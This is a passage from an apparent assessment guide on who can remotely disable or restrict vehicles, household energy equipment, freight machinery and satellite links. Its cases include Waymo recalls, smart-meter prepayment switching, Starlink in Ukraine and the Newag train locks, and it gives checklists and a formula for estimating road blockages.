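| November, manual traffic control | 4,488 | Cars could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Update completed on 6 November |

Waymo finished the hand-signal repair almost two weeks before it filed the recall, so the public learned that the cars needed the repair only after Waymo had made it. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer asks owners to bring their cars in, and many never do. Repairing cars without waiting for owners is an advantage for safety, but it also means that a legal notice can come too late for anyone outside the company to object to a change.

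Freeway service had not resumed by 30 November. Waymo is keeping driverless cars off freeways until it has a repair for the closed-lane fault, though it continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so riders can still use the service but without the faster freeway routes.

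Waymo says that its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that firm conclusions are difficult because the software and vehicles keep changing. A fleet can earn an excellent safety record on versions it no longer runs, and the next update reaches every car even if it is worse.

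Neither company was trying to coerce its passengers. Apollo Go's cars broke down, and Waymo withdrew a service it had strong commercial reasons to keep selling. The two cases are good evidence that a single fault or decision can change where a large fleet goes, but they don't show whether people would give in to someone who disrupted a fleet to coerce them.

### Why the repair path can also deliver denial

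A car checks only where an order comes from, so it would carry out an order to avoid an opposition party's neighbourhood just as it carries out one to avoid flooded roads.

A repair and an order to withhold transport would reach the cars through the same remote channel, so removing the channel would also prevent remote repairs. Waymo needed to keep thousands of cars away from construction crews, and waiting for each one to visit a workshop would have left the crews in danger. The channel is good for this work because it reaches every car quickly without anyone else's consent, which would also make it useful to someone who wanted to withhold transport.

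A controller can restore service much faster after cutting it off deliberately than after withdrawing it for safety. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents, but took more than five weeks to start returning to freeways because it had to find and fix the faults. A controller who closed the same roads on purpose would have nothing to repair and could reopen them as soon as people complied.

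## Finding who can cut or ration electricity

Everyone on a grid shares one supply, so if enough power plants stop at once, people hundreds of kilometres away can lose their electricity. An assessor therefore has to find out both who can cut off a particular home and who can disrupt the supply for everyone, since these are often different organisations.

### Why supply must match demand

Wires do not store electricity, so power plants have to produce it at the moment people use it. Many plants use heavy spinning machines that all turn in step, and the speed of these machines sets the frequency of the current, which in Europe is 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. If people draw more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes out of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Grid operators pay some plants to adjust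 their output within seconds. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects whole districts to save the rest of the grid.

Solar inverters react to the frequency too. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe, explains that European inverters must disconnect if the frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 hertz. This protects the equipment, but a large enough disturbance can therefore disconnect working inverters and worsen the shortage.

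Network operators have long been able to black out a district by opening a switch at a substation. That cuts off everyone on the line, including any hospital or police station without its own supply. Newer equipment lets more organisations give commands, and some of them can choose much more precisely whom to cut off.

| What receives the command | Who can usually give it | Whom it can reach | What a household can do |
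|---|---|---|---|
| Substation switch | Network operator | Everyone in a street or district | Use its own generator or backup battery, if it has one |
| Home solar inverter or battery | Maker, installer, or a company managing many homes' equipment | One home, one model or every connected unit | Disconnect it from the internet beforehand, and draw power from the grid |
| Smart meter with a disconnect switch | Energy supplier | One home | Pay or appeal, since bypassing the meter is illegal and dangerous |
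| Heat pump or car charger in a grid scheme | Network operator | One home technically, though the rules may allow only area-wide limits | Use its own solar power, or wait |
| Thermostat in an energy-saving programme | Utility or thermostat maker | One home or everyone enrolled | Turn it back, unless the programme blocks this |

### Inverters and their makers' servers

A solar panel needs an inverter to supply a grid. *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary from the International Energy Agency, describes the inverter as the control point of a solar or battery installation. Someone with full remote access to an inverter can start or stop it, change its output and replace its software.

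A home inverter usually connects to the maker's servers through the household's router or a SIM card. The owner's phone app and the installer's website go through the same servers, so the maker decides what everyone else may do. According to SolarPower Europe's study, installers can generally reach only the systems they fitted. Aggregators, companies that run many home systems as if they were one power station, can raise and lower output. The grid operator normally has no direct access to a home system.

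At solar plants larger than about 1,000 kilowatts, the maker usually loses direct access once the plant is running, and the plant's operator checks commands through its own control system. The maker still has indirect access through the software updates it supplies. But 65% of Europe's 337 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2024 was on roofs, where makers most often have direct access.

Other companies can have access on a similar scale. Solarman, a platform for managing solar installations from many brands, can reach roughly 200 GW of capacity, according to SolarPower Europe. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws in the platform that let an intruder take over any account.

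Switching off one home's inverter is a weak way to coerce the people who live there, because the house draws from the grid instead and the owner loses only some cheap electricity and any payment for the surplus. A home without a grid connection is much more vulnerable. Switching off enough inverters at once could cause a blackout, which is more useful to a state threatening another state than to a company or government trying to punish particular people.

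Home solar is also less useful in a blackout than many owners expect. European rules require the inverter to disconnect when the grid fails, partly so that it does not send power into lines that repair crews believe are dead. Only a system with a separate backup mode can keep the house running.

An owner can disconnect the inverter from the internet and still generate power, but loses remote monitoring and sometimes part of the warranty. Few owners seem to do so. DNV estimated that more than 90% of smaller systems were online, though it assumed 70% for its calculations.

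### How much capacity Chinese makers can reach

The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) says two Chinese companies controlled remote access to 168 GW of solar capacity in the EU as of 2023. ESMC represents European competitors of those companies, and the figure comes from a paper calling for the EU to bar the Chinese companies' products from the grid.

The 168 GW figure is the sum of the 114 GW that Huawei and the 54 GW that Sungrow shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023, according to SolarPower Europe's study. Nobody measured how many of those inverters the makers can reach. The figure includes units in large plants, where direct access is unusual, and units that owners keep offline or have scrapped. If the makers could reach 70% of the total, as DNV assumed, that would be about 118 GW.

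*EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears* (Abnett, Twidale and Chestney, Reuters, June 2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that Europe's grid contained more than 200 GW of Chinese-made inverter capacity. This figure counts installed equipment from all Chinese makers, not working remote access. It may not be independent of ESMC's figure, because Reuters had credited ESMC with an estimate of over 200 GW a year earlier. *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (Groothuis, 2025), a Dutch MEP's question to the European Commission, gives 219 GW for six Chinese vendors and cites SolarPower Europe's study. An assessor should not treat the 168, 200 and 219 GW figures as three separate confirmations.

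Even the discounted figure is worrying, since SolarPower Europe's study suggests that an attack on 3 GW could have significant effects, though the effect of a shutdown would also depend on the sunshine and reserves available at the time. Firms outside China have this access too. SMA of Germany shipped 30 GW over the same period, and SolarEdge of Israel shipped 25 GW. ESMC's secretary general, Christoph Podewils, said that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). The EU's recent funding restrictions and Lithuania's limits on remote access respond to concerns about who might use the switch.

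### Equipment that suppliers have disabled

In November 2024 some inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Deye told the German technology site heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only a few inverters had shown the message and that nobody had controlled them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and the warning appeared automatically when the check failed. Its contracts forbid distributors from selling products in the United States that lack American safety certification.

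Sol-Ark, an American company whose own inverters contain Deye's hardware and software, said that unauthorised sales had caused the problem and that it had no control over Deye's actions. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024), a German blogger's account, takes Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye shut the inverters down over the internet and that offline units would keep working. Deye's account and the blogger's differ on whether anyone sent a command. The difference hardly matters to the household, because Deye had built in a means of blocking the inverters in countries where it did not want them sold. Owners who may never have heard of the sales restriction lost their solar power, and Sol-Ark offered them replacements at a reduced price.

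Battery makers have used remote control more openly, for safety. In March 2022 the German company Senec put three models of home battery into standby after reports of explosions in three houses with its storage systems. pv magazine's *Senec remotely switches off its residential batteries after explosion in Germany* (2022) reports that solar power kept flowing but the batteries could neither store nor deliver energy. Senec could not reach batteries that were offline. In the United States, Tesla recalled about 10,500 Powerwall 2 home batteries after 22 reports of overheating, five of them involving fire. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025), Tesla remotely drained the affected batteries that were online until it could replace them.

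Both companies had good reasons, and an owner would probably accept losing a battery to protect the house. The cases are still the best evidence that makers can disable home energy equipment in bulk, because both companies disabled working products in people's homes.

#### Reports of unexplained parts

Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries. The story relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

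Schneier's criticism is fair. DNV has looked for back doors when testing inverters and found no direct evidence of an intentional one. It says that makers of industrial equipment commonly include an extra cellular connection for reliability and support, and often document it badly. An undocumented radio could still bypass a firewall that the buyer relies on. But finding one would not show that anyone had used it, and DW knew of no case in which someone had used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

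The Deye, Senec and Tesla cases needed no hidden parts. An assessor who spends the whole budget looking for hidden radios may overlook the ordinary internet connection described in the manual.

### The switch in the meter

A smart meter can contain a switch that the energy supplier operates remotely. The supplier can use it to cut off one home's electricity without cutting off the neighbours', which the inverter maker cannot do.

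British suppliers have used the function to collect debts. They send a command that switches the meter from credit, where the household pays a bill afterwards, to prepayment, where it pays first. The meter then counts down a balance and can cut off the supply when the balance runs out, without anyone at the company having to decide that day to disconnect the home. This is the same kind of coercion as a car lender's use of a starter-interrupt device.

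To force a customer with an older meter onto prepayment, the supplier needed a court warrant to enter the home and fit a new meter. A supplier can switch a smart meter to prepayment without a visit, according to the consumer group Which?'s guide *Can your energy company force you to have a prepayment meter?*, and without a warrant, according to the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Pre-payment meters crisis hits ‘smart’ customers*. Suppliers still had to give at least seven working days' notice.

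#### How many homes

The BBC (2022) reported that suppliers had remotely switched more than 152,000 households in 2021, up from 95,000 in 2020. The 2020 total seems to add about 56,000 electricity switches to 39,000 gas switches, so a home that had both would count twice. A ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022) shows that the underlying data from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, also include switches unrelated to debt.

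Ofgem later had suppliers review more than 150,000 cases of involuntary prepayment from January 2022 to January 2023. Ofgem's *Suppliers commit to a further £18.6million customer compensation and debt write off* says that these included both remote switches and meters fitted under warrant. The review excluded British Gas, which faced a separate investigation. Zawya's *More than 94,000 prepayment meters forcibly installed in Britain in 2022* gives the number of meters installed under warrant that year. That figure includes British Gas, so subtracting it from Ofgem's total would not give the number of remote switches. The number of remote switches can safely be put at tens of thousands a year, but any more exact figure would be a guess.

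When asked how many customers had lost their supply because of a remote switch, the energy minister replied that the department did not hold the data (Stuart 2022, *Energy*). Citizens Advice's *Kept in the dark* describes one customer, Shamima, whose supplier moved her to prepayment over a debt. When she could not afford to top up, she lost her power and could not charge her breathing machine.

#### What the regulator changed

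In early 2023, after a Times investigation into British Gas, Ofgem asked suppliers to stop forced installations of prepayment meters, and they also agreed to pause remote switches to prepayment. Ofgem (2023) acknowledged that it had to ask because it had no statutory power to ban either practice. New rules became part of every supplier's licence that November, according to Ofgem's *Compensation for involuntary installation of prepayment meters* (2024). Before imposing prepayment, a supplier must now try to contact the customer at least 10 times and must make a welfare visit. It may not install a meter by force where someone is over 75 or under two, or needs a continuous supply for health reasons.

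The review found that suppliers had fitted a meter under warrant when it was unsafe or impractical in fewer than 1% of cases. Bad records and poor procedures affected many more people, and suppliers agreed to compensate 40,000 customers. British Gas settled its own case in 2026. It paid £20 million into a redress fund and agreed to write off up to £70 million of debt. Ofgem found that the company's management had received warnings about some of the failings in reviews in 2018 and 2021.

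The welfare visit is probably the most valuable of these changes, because a visitor may notice a breathing machine that someone changing a setting in an office cannot see. Remote switching had removed that chance, along with the need for a magistrate to approve a warrant. However, as with a car, the command still works if the supplier skips the visit or a government orders the supplier to cut off a critic.

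### Schemes that turn household devices down

Car chargers and heat pumps can overload a local cable if a whole street runs them at once. Grid operators would like to turn some of them down for an hour or two, which is cheaper than digging up the road to lay a thicker cable.

Section 14a of Germany's energy law lets the local network operator reduce how much power certain household devices draw from the grid when the network is close to overloading, but the operator must leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts. For equipment installed since January 2024, the rule covers heat pumps, private car chargers, air conditioners and home batteries. Corrently, a German energy service, gives the threshold for including air conditioners and batteries as 4.2 kilowatts. The limit does not apply to lights, cookers or anything else in the home. In return, the household pays lower network charges, and the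 operator may not refuse to connect the device because the local grid is short of capacity.

A car charging at the guaranteed minimum of 4.2 kilowatts gains roughly 20 kilometres of range an hour, so charging overnight adds enough for most people's commute. Threatening to impose the limit would therefore not coerce many people.

According to a technical guide from SMA, the inverter maker, the grid operator sends the order to limit power through the company that runs the meter to a smart meter gateway in the home. The order then goes to a control unit and finally to either the device or an energy manager, a small computer that divides the permitted power among several devices and can add power from the household's rooftop solar panels. The household cannot lift the limit, but with an energy manager it can choose which devices run first.

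Each gateway belongs to one connection, so someone could use the equipment to limit a single home's power, even though the law allows limits only to relieve the network. An assessor should also test whether the control unit rejects an order below 4.2 kilowatts. If it accepts any number, the guaranteed minimum holds only as long as the sender respects it.

In thermostat programmes, utilities pay customers to let them adjust the air conditioning on hot days, but customers can usually reverse the change. In August 2022, Xcel Energy blocked about 22,000 Colorado households from doing so during an energy emergency, leaving them in hot homes for several hours. They had volunteered for the programme, but some had not realised that they could lose control of their thermostats.

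PV Tech's *Addressing the growing cybersecurity concerns within solar* describes a British rule that requires car chargers to have a built-in delay timer, which gives the grid time to adjust if many chargers are told to switch on or off together. The timer would not help a driver whose charger someone had singled out.

### A checklist for tracing control over supply

An assessor can start with a few typical homes and a large solar plant, then work towards the companies that serve them:

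1. List every device that can cut, limit or feed in electricity, including the meter, inverter, battery, heat pump, car charger and thermostat.
2. For each device, find out which server it obeys, who runs that server and who else has an account on it.
3. Record whether a command can pick out one home, one model or one district, or whether it reaches everyone.
4. Add up the capacity that each maker, aggregator and software platform can reach. Count connected equipment, and keep that figure separate from sales.
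5. Take the device offline and see whether it still works after several weeks, since some products check their authorisation only from time to time.
6. Ask what happens without any command, for example when prepaid credit runs out or a licence check fails.
7. Test guaranteed minimums and local overrides on the equipment itself. Send a limit below the legal minimum and see whether the device obeys.
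8. Find out who must approve a disconnection, and whether anyone has to visit the home first.
9. Ask the regulator how many homes lost power through remote commands last year, and whether it has the authority to stop the practice.

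## Finding who controls freight, machinery and their communications

Moving a container from ship to shop involves several companies' software, and some of those companies can delay it without owning the goods, the port or the truck. An assessor can trace command paths through freight much as they would for vehicles and electricity, but has to follow the goods from machine to machine, because a delivery stops if any stage stops.

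### How freight comes to depend on a few controllers

At a modern port, a program called a terminal operating system controls which container a crane lifts next, where it goes in the yard and which truck may collect it. Without the program, staff don't know which of thousands of similar containers holds a shipment of medicine. In July 2023 ransomware disabled this system at Nagoya, Japan's largest port by cargo, and containers stopped moving for more than two days although the cranes still worked.

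Dispatch software does a similar job on the road by assigning loads to trucks. If it fails, a haulier can phone its drivers and work more slowly from paper for a while, but it can't do this with driverless trucks.

| Stage | What gives the orders | Who may be able to stop it | What staff can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port crane | Its own control computer, following the terminal operating system | Terminal operator, crane maker, software supplier | Work it from the cab, if the control computer still runs |
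| Dispatch | An online service that assigns loads | Haulier, software supplier | Phone the drivers |
| Warehouse robots | A central program that plans their routes | Warehouse company, robot maker | Fetch goods by hand, if there is room to walk |
| Driverless truck | Its own computer, with remote assistance | Driving-software company, truck maker | Put a driver in it, if it still has working controls |
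| Mobile or satellite link | The network operator's servers | Network operator, or a government that can order it to act | Switch networks, if the machine has the equipment |

Warehouse robots are already common. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 103,000 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide in 2024. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 sites, and that a new AI model would coordinate the robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon designs, builds, owns and controls its robots. Other warehouse operators buy or rent theirs, so it is important to know who owns the manufacturer.

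In a typical robotic warehouse, each robot slides under a set of shelves and carries it to a worker who stays in one place. A central program gives each robot permission to enter the next stretch of floor, so that two of them don't collide. If the program stops, the robots stop too, and workers can't easily fetch the goods themselves because the shelves often stand too close together for people to walk between them.

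Driverless trucks are much rarer. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat, to observe but not drive, because the truck's maker, PACCAR, asked it to. Aurora said its system did not need the observer. PACCAR could therefore change how Aurora ran the service, even though it had no part in running it. In early 2026 Aurora reported 250,000 driverless miles and planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The United States has roughly three million heavy trucks that pull trailers, so stopping Aurora's whole fleet would inconvenience its customers but hardly affect the country's freight.

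For now, then, someone could disrupt far more freight through software at a port, a large warehouse or a communications network than on the road. The best evidence of what a network supplier can do comes from a war.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Users connect through a terminal, a small dish that exchanges signals with passing satellites. SpaceX can identify and locate each terminal, so it can refuse service to a chosen terminal or to every terminal in an area. Users cannot override this, even if they own the dish.

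SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet soon after Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the army came to rely on it to fly drones and direct artillery. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) says that private donations and a contract with an American aid agency paid for the service.

People often confuse two disputes about events in 2022. In the first, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with drone boats guided through Starlink. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. SpaceX therefore withheld a service rather than cutting one off, though the result was much the same for the Ukrainian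 planners. According to SBS, the biography says that Musk had spoken to senior Russian officials and feared a "mini-Pearl Harbor".

The second dispute is about an actual cut in Starlink coverage. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine, and the cut probably covered Russian-held territory as well. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places the outage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian troops were trying to encircle Russian forces. Reuters relied on three unnamed people for the order itself, and SpaceX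 called the reporting inaccurate. Exactly why Musk gave the order and how long the outage lasted remain unclear. If the cut happened as described, it delayed the Ukrainian army but did not stop it from retaking Beryslav that November.

In both disputes, the decision rested with one man who held no public office in either country. He was not coercing Ukraine in either case, because he made no demand it could meet to get the service back. But in February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk said the report was false. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but promised that he never would.

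#### The 2026 whitelist

By January 2026 Russian forces were fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, says in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that this extended the drones' range and let them threaten Ukrainian supply lines further behind the front. Russia had obtained thousands of terminals on the black market in Central Asia, according to TechSpot (2026).

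SpaceX seems to have responded in stages. On 1 February Musk posted that its steps against unauthorised Russian use appeared to have worked. Ukraine's cabinet also adopted a whitelist, a register of approved terminals. The Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* explains that only authorised terminals may operate in Ukraine and that the ministry runs the scheme with SpaceX. On 5 February SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre.

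OSW reports that Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days, and it calls the block one of several causes of their trouble. The Institute for the Study of War said the block was already weakening Russian attacks on Ukrainian logistics. Russia also had a partial substitute, because drones can use 4G modems with stolen SIM cards, as Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones* notes.

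A whitelist cuts off everyone who isn't on it, so the controller doesn't have to pick out the people to cut off, as selective denial usually requires. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that the change to a Starlink whitelist caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems and that the vast majority of users had registered. A few still lost service through no fault of their own. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* (2026) tells people whose terminals don't work that the list so far covers applications made by the end of 3 February, and that later ones must wait for the next batch.

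Ukraine now has a say in which Starlink terminals work on its territory, which it did not have in 2022. But SpaceX still turns the terminals on and off, so Ukraine's list of approved terminals only has an effect while the company honours it.

### Why the network supplier can have more control than the owner

A haulier can stop its own trucks, but the company that connects them to a network may also be able to stop rival hauliers' trucks and the cranes, scanners and card readers of any other business in the same district that uses its network. The company would not need access to any of the machines, and inspecting a truck would not reveal how easily someone could cut its connection.

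A fault can disrupt service just as widely. In July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's internal software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian commanders reported losing it along the whole front. A government can get a similar result by ordering mobile operators to shut down a region's internet.

As with cars, proper encryption keeps the supplier from forging orders, so it can strand a truck by cutting its connection but can't redirect it. Nor can it stop every machine this way. A tractor with a farmer in the cab can go on ploughing without a connection, while a driverless truck may be programmed to stop.

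Owners often overestimate how much backup they have. Two SIM cards from different brands are no protection if both brands rent the same masts, and a satellite dish bought in case the mobile network fails may become the everyday connection because it works better. Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere farm machinery, agreed in 2024 to use Starlink to connect machines in fields with poor mobile coverage. Farmers who accept the offer get a better service, but another company can then interrupt it.

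### The farm machines taken from Melitopol

Deere's machines were already known for remote locking. In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. Some went only to a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and people in Ukraine could track them through their GPS equipment. The thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely.

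Accounts differ on who remotely disabled the John Deere tractors stolen in Ukraine. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer, and Entrepreneur credits the manufacturer. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* notes that the reports it had seen did not identify who was responsible. Most of the story comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but it has some support. According to DW, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely.

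It matters who sent the command. If a dealer can lock machines, so can every other dealer with similar access, and an assessor has many more accounts to check than if only the manufacturer could lock them.

Locking the harvesters did not get them back. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and could sell the harvesters for parts anyway. Some experts told DW that the software could be hacked. Few people would object to locking a stolen harvester, but the same command would also lock one that a farmer had paid for.

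### The Newag trains

In 2017 Newag, a Polish train maker, delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland. Four years later the railway asked for bids to carry out a major service. SPS, an independent workshop, won the contract over Newag and a third company, but then could not get the trains to start. In 2022 SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why.

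The researchers copied the software from the trains' computers and found code that disabled a train under certain conditions. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, an account from a company that campaigns for repair rights, says that the first version of the code locked a train after it had stood still for ten days. Newag blamed SPS's workmanship. Then two trains still waiting to go to SPS failed in the same way, and Newag got them running. The researchers later found that the limit on those trains had been changed to 21 days and that the software also used GPS to check whether the train was near a known workshop. One batch of trains shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, the third bidder's home town, and left passengers stranded.

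Another train locked according to the date. Woźniak writes in *Newag admits* that it stopped working every year on 21 November and recovered on 1 December, then stopped again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021.

Operators told Polish members of parliament that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, a job that took the company ten minutes, according to the researchers' summary of a later talk, Chaos Computer Club's *We've not been trained for this*.

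#### Newag's denial

Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna* (2025) says that the company never installed anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance makes up about 5% of Newag's business and that the company would lose orders for new trains if its trains were unreliable. It also says that neither the railway nor SPS ever asked for a licence for the control software, and that the hackers' interference may have caused faults.

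The argument about motive has some force, but 5% of a train maker's business can still be worth protecting. The suggestion that the hackers caused the faults is much weaker. The trains had stopped before anyone hired the hackers, and Newag states in its lawsuit that they installed no modified software. Woźniak explains that they changed stored settings rather than the program, because altering the program would have meant certifying the trains again. Dragon Sector and SPS have an interest in the outcome, but Poland's computer emergency response team found their conclusions trustworthy. The evidence that the locks existed is strong, but no one has publicly established who put them there.

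#### The court cases

Newag has sued SPS and the researchers twice. iFixit reports that Newag is claiming about 6.5 million złoty in Warsaw for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and 5.1 million in Gdańsk for unfair competition and infringement of personal rights. The Warsaw case opened in August 2024, when the judge rejected Newag's request to hear it in private. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the trains' lost working time.

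Prosecutors in Kraków are conducting a separate criminal investigation. Bilewicz (2024), then acting national prosecutor, told parliament that it concerned whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. Myrcha (2025), a deputy justice minister, wrote in February 2025 that the investigation was continuing and that one of its main aims was to identify who had introduced the locks. The evidence at that stage did not support a charge of endangering the public.

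### The modems on American port cranes

About 80% of the cranes that unload container ships at American ports come from one Chinese state-owned company, ZPMC. In March 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a congressional investigation had found more than a dozen cellular modems on crane components at one port, and another modem in a second port's server room. Some of the modems had working connections to the parts that operate the cranes.

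Two committees of the House of Representatives published their findings that September. They concluded that ZPMC or a contractor had installed the modems, that the cranes could work without them, and that the modems could provide a way round a port's firewalls. Some ports had not asked for them. One port told the committees that it knew the modems were there but could not explain why.

ZPMC said its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk, and the American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach involving them. There is a plausible innocent explanation for the modems, because manufacturers often fit them to monitor wear and plan maintenance, as DNV found with inverters. But a Coast Guard admiral said in February 2024 that the cranes' design could allow people to control and reprogram them remotely, and that Coast Guard teams had assessed 92 of the more than 200 Chinese-made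 cranes in the United States.

The case is good evidence that the modems gave access to the cranes, but nobody is known to have used one to stop a crane, and the case is not evidence that anyone intended to. Relying on one maker is worrying even without the modems. A port with cranes from several makers could lose one maker's cranes and still unload ships, though more slowly. Many American terminals get most of their cranes from a single maker and would have few left if they lost those.

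### What would have limited the controller in each case

SpaceX's decisions in 2022 followed its owner's judgement, so nobody could have predicted them by inspecting a terminal. A contract could have specified where the service had to work and who could suspend it. That would have given Ukraine a claim against the company afterwards, but it could not have kept the terminals running that night.

The Melitopol lock needs a rule about what proof of theft a dealer or manufacturer must have before sending the command.

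The locks on the Polish trains were already on board and were triggered by a date, a place or a long enough wait, without any remote command, so disconnecting the trains from the mobile network would not have prevented them. Another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, got round the location check by unplugging the GPS receiver, but the other conditions could be found only by reading the software. When car lenders use starter-interrupt devices to coerce borrowers, the borrowers know what the lender wants. If someone locked the trains to win repair work, that was closer to fraud, because the railway was not told of any demand and believed that its trains had broken down.

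The crane modems are the simplest to deal with. A port that doesn't need a modem can remove it, after checking that no safety or maintenance function depends on it.

### Questions for a logistics operator

1. Which programs must be working before you can release a container, load a truck or run the warehouse? How long can you manage without each one, and when did you last try?
2. Who outside your company can stop or change your cranes, robots and trucks? Include makers, dealers, software suppliers and lenders.
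3. Which modems are on your machines, including any you did not order, and who pays for their connections?
4. Does your backup connection use different masts, cables and satellites from the main one?
5. What does each machine do when it loses its connection? Can you demonstrate it?
6. Can your network supplier cut off one area or one device? Who decides, how much notice must it give, and whom do you call at night?
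7. If your terminals need official approval, who registers them, and how long would a replacement take?
8. Has a machine ever failed after standing idle, moving to a particular place or visiting another company's workshop? What did the maker do to restart it, and what did it charge?
9. Do your licences let an independent expert read the software and publish any fault?
10. What proof does a maker or dealer need before it locks a machine as stolen, and how quickly could you get a wrongly locked one released?

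## Estimating how much a shutdown would stop

A fleet that shuts down can block other traffic if its cars stop in the road, and its passengers have to find another way to travel even if the cars park neatly and only refuse bookings. An assessor should estimate these two harms separately, because a fleet can be big enough to jam a road long before a city depends on it. The roughly 100 robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan jammed traffic even though the city did not yet depend on them.

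### Stopped vehicles blocking roads

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated traffic on a three-lane road in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* and stopped some of the cars at random, as if someone had disabled them remotely. The other cars kept a safe gap and changed lanes when that brought them and their neighbours closer to their desired speeds. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and crept past the stopped cars in about 15%. The runs ranged from no stopped cars to every car stopped, so the 85% is not an estimate of the risk to a real city.

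The more useful result was the reason traffic ceased. It did so when stopped cars happened to line up across all the lanes and left no gap to drive through, and the number of other cars on the road made little difference. The chance of such a line-up depends only on geometry, so a formula can give it without a simulation:

$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

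- $P$ is the probability that stopped cars block every lane somewhere on the road.
- $\ell$ is the number of lanes.
- $L$ is the length of the road.
- $\rho$ is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane.
- $s$ is the distance, measured between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes, below which no third car can squeeze between them. The model sets it at 14 metres, twice the 7 metres that a car takes up in dense traffic.

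On a two-lane road 1 km long, 6 stopped cars in each lane make 36 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes. With $s$ at 0.014 km, the chance that any one pair blocks the road is 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. The chance that no pair blocks it is $0.972^{36}$, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of a complete blockage. Vivek and colleagues put the chance at about 60%, and point out that 6 cars per kilometre is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic.

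The chance of a blockage depends heavily on the number of stopped cars. On the same road, it is 22% with 3 stopped cars per lane and 98% with 12. An extra lane lowers the chance considerably, to about 15% with 6 stopped cars per lane on a three-lane road. On a single-lane road, the formula gives 100% for even one stopped car, because nobody can get round it.

The formula closely matched the simulations. It also worked when the researchers took recorded positions of real cars on American roads and randomly chose some to count as stopped. Nobody has tested it against a real mass shutdown. New York's accident records could not provide a test because they never showed more than about 30 crashes at once.

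#### Manhattan

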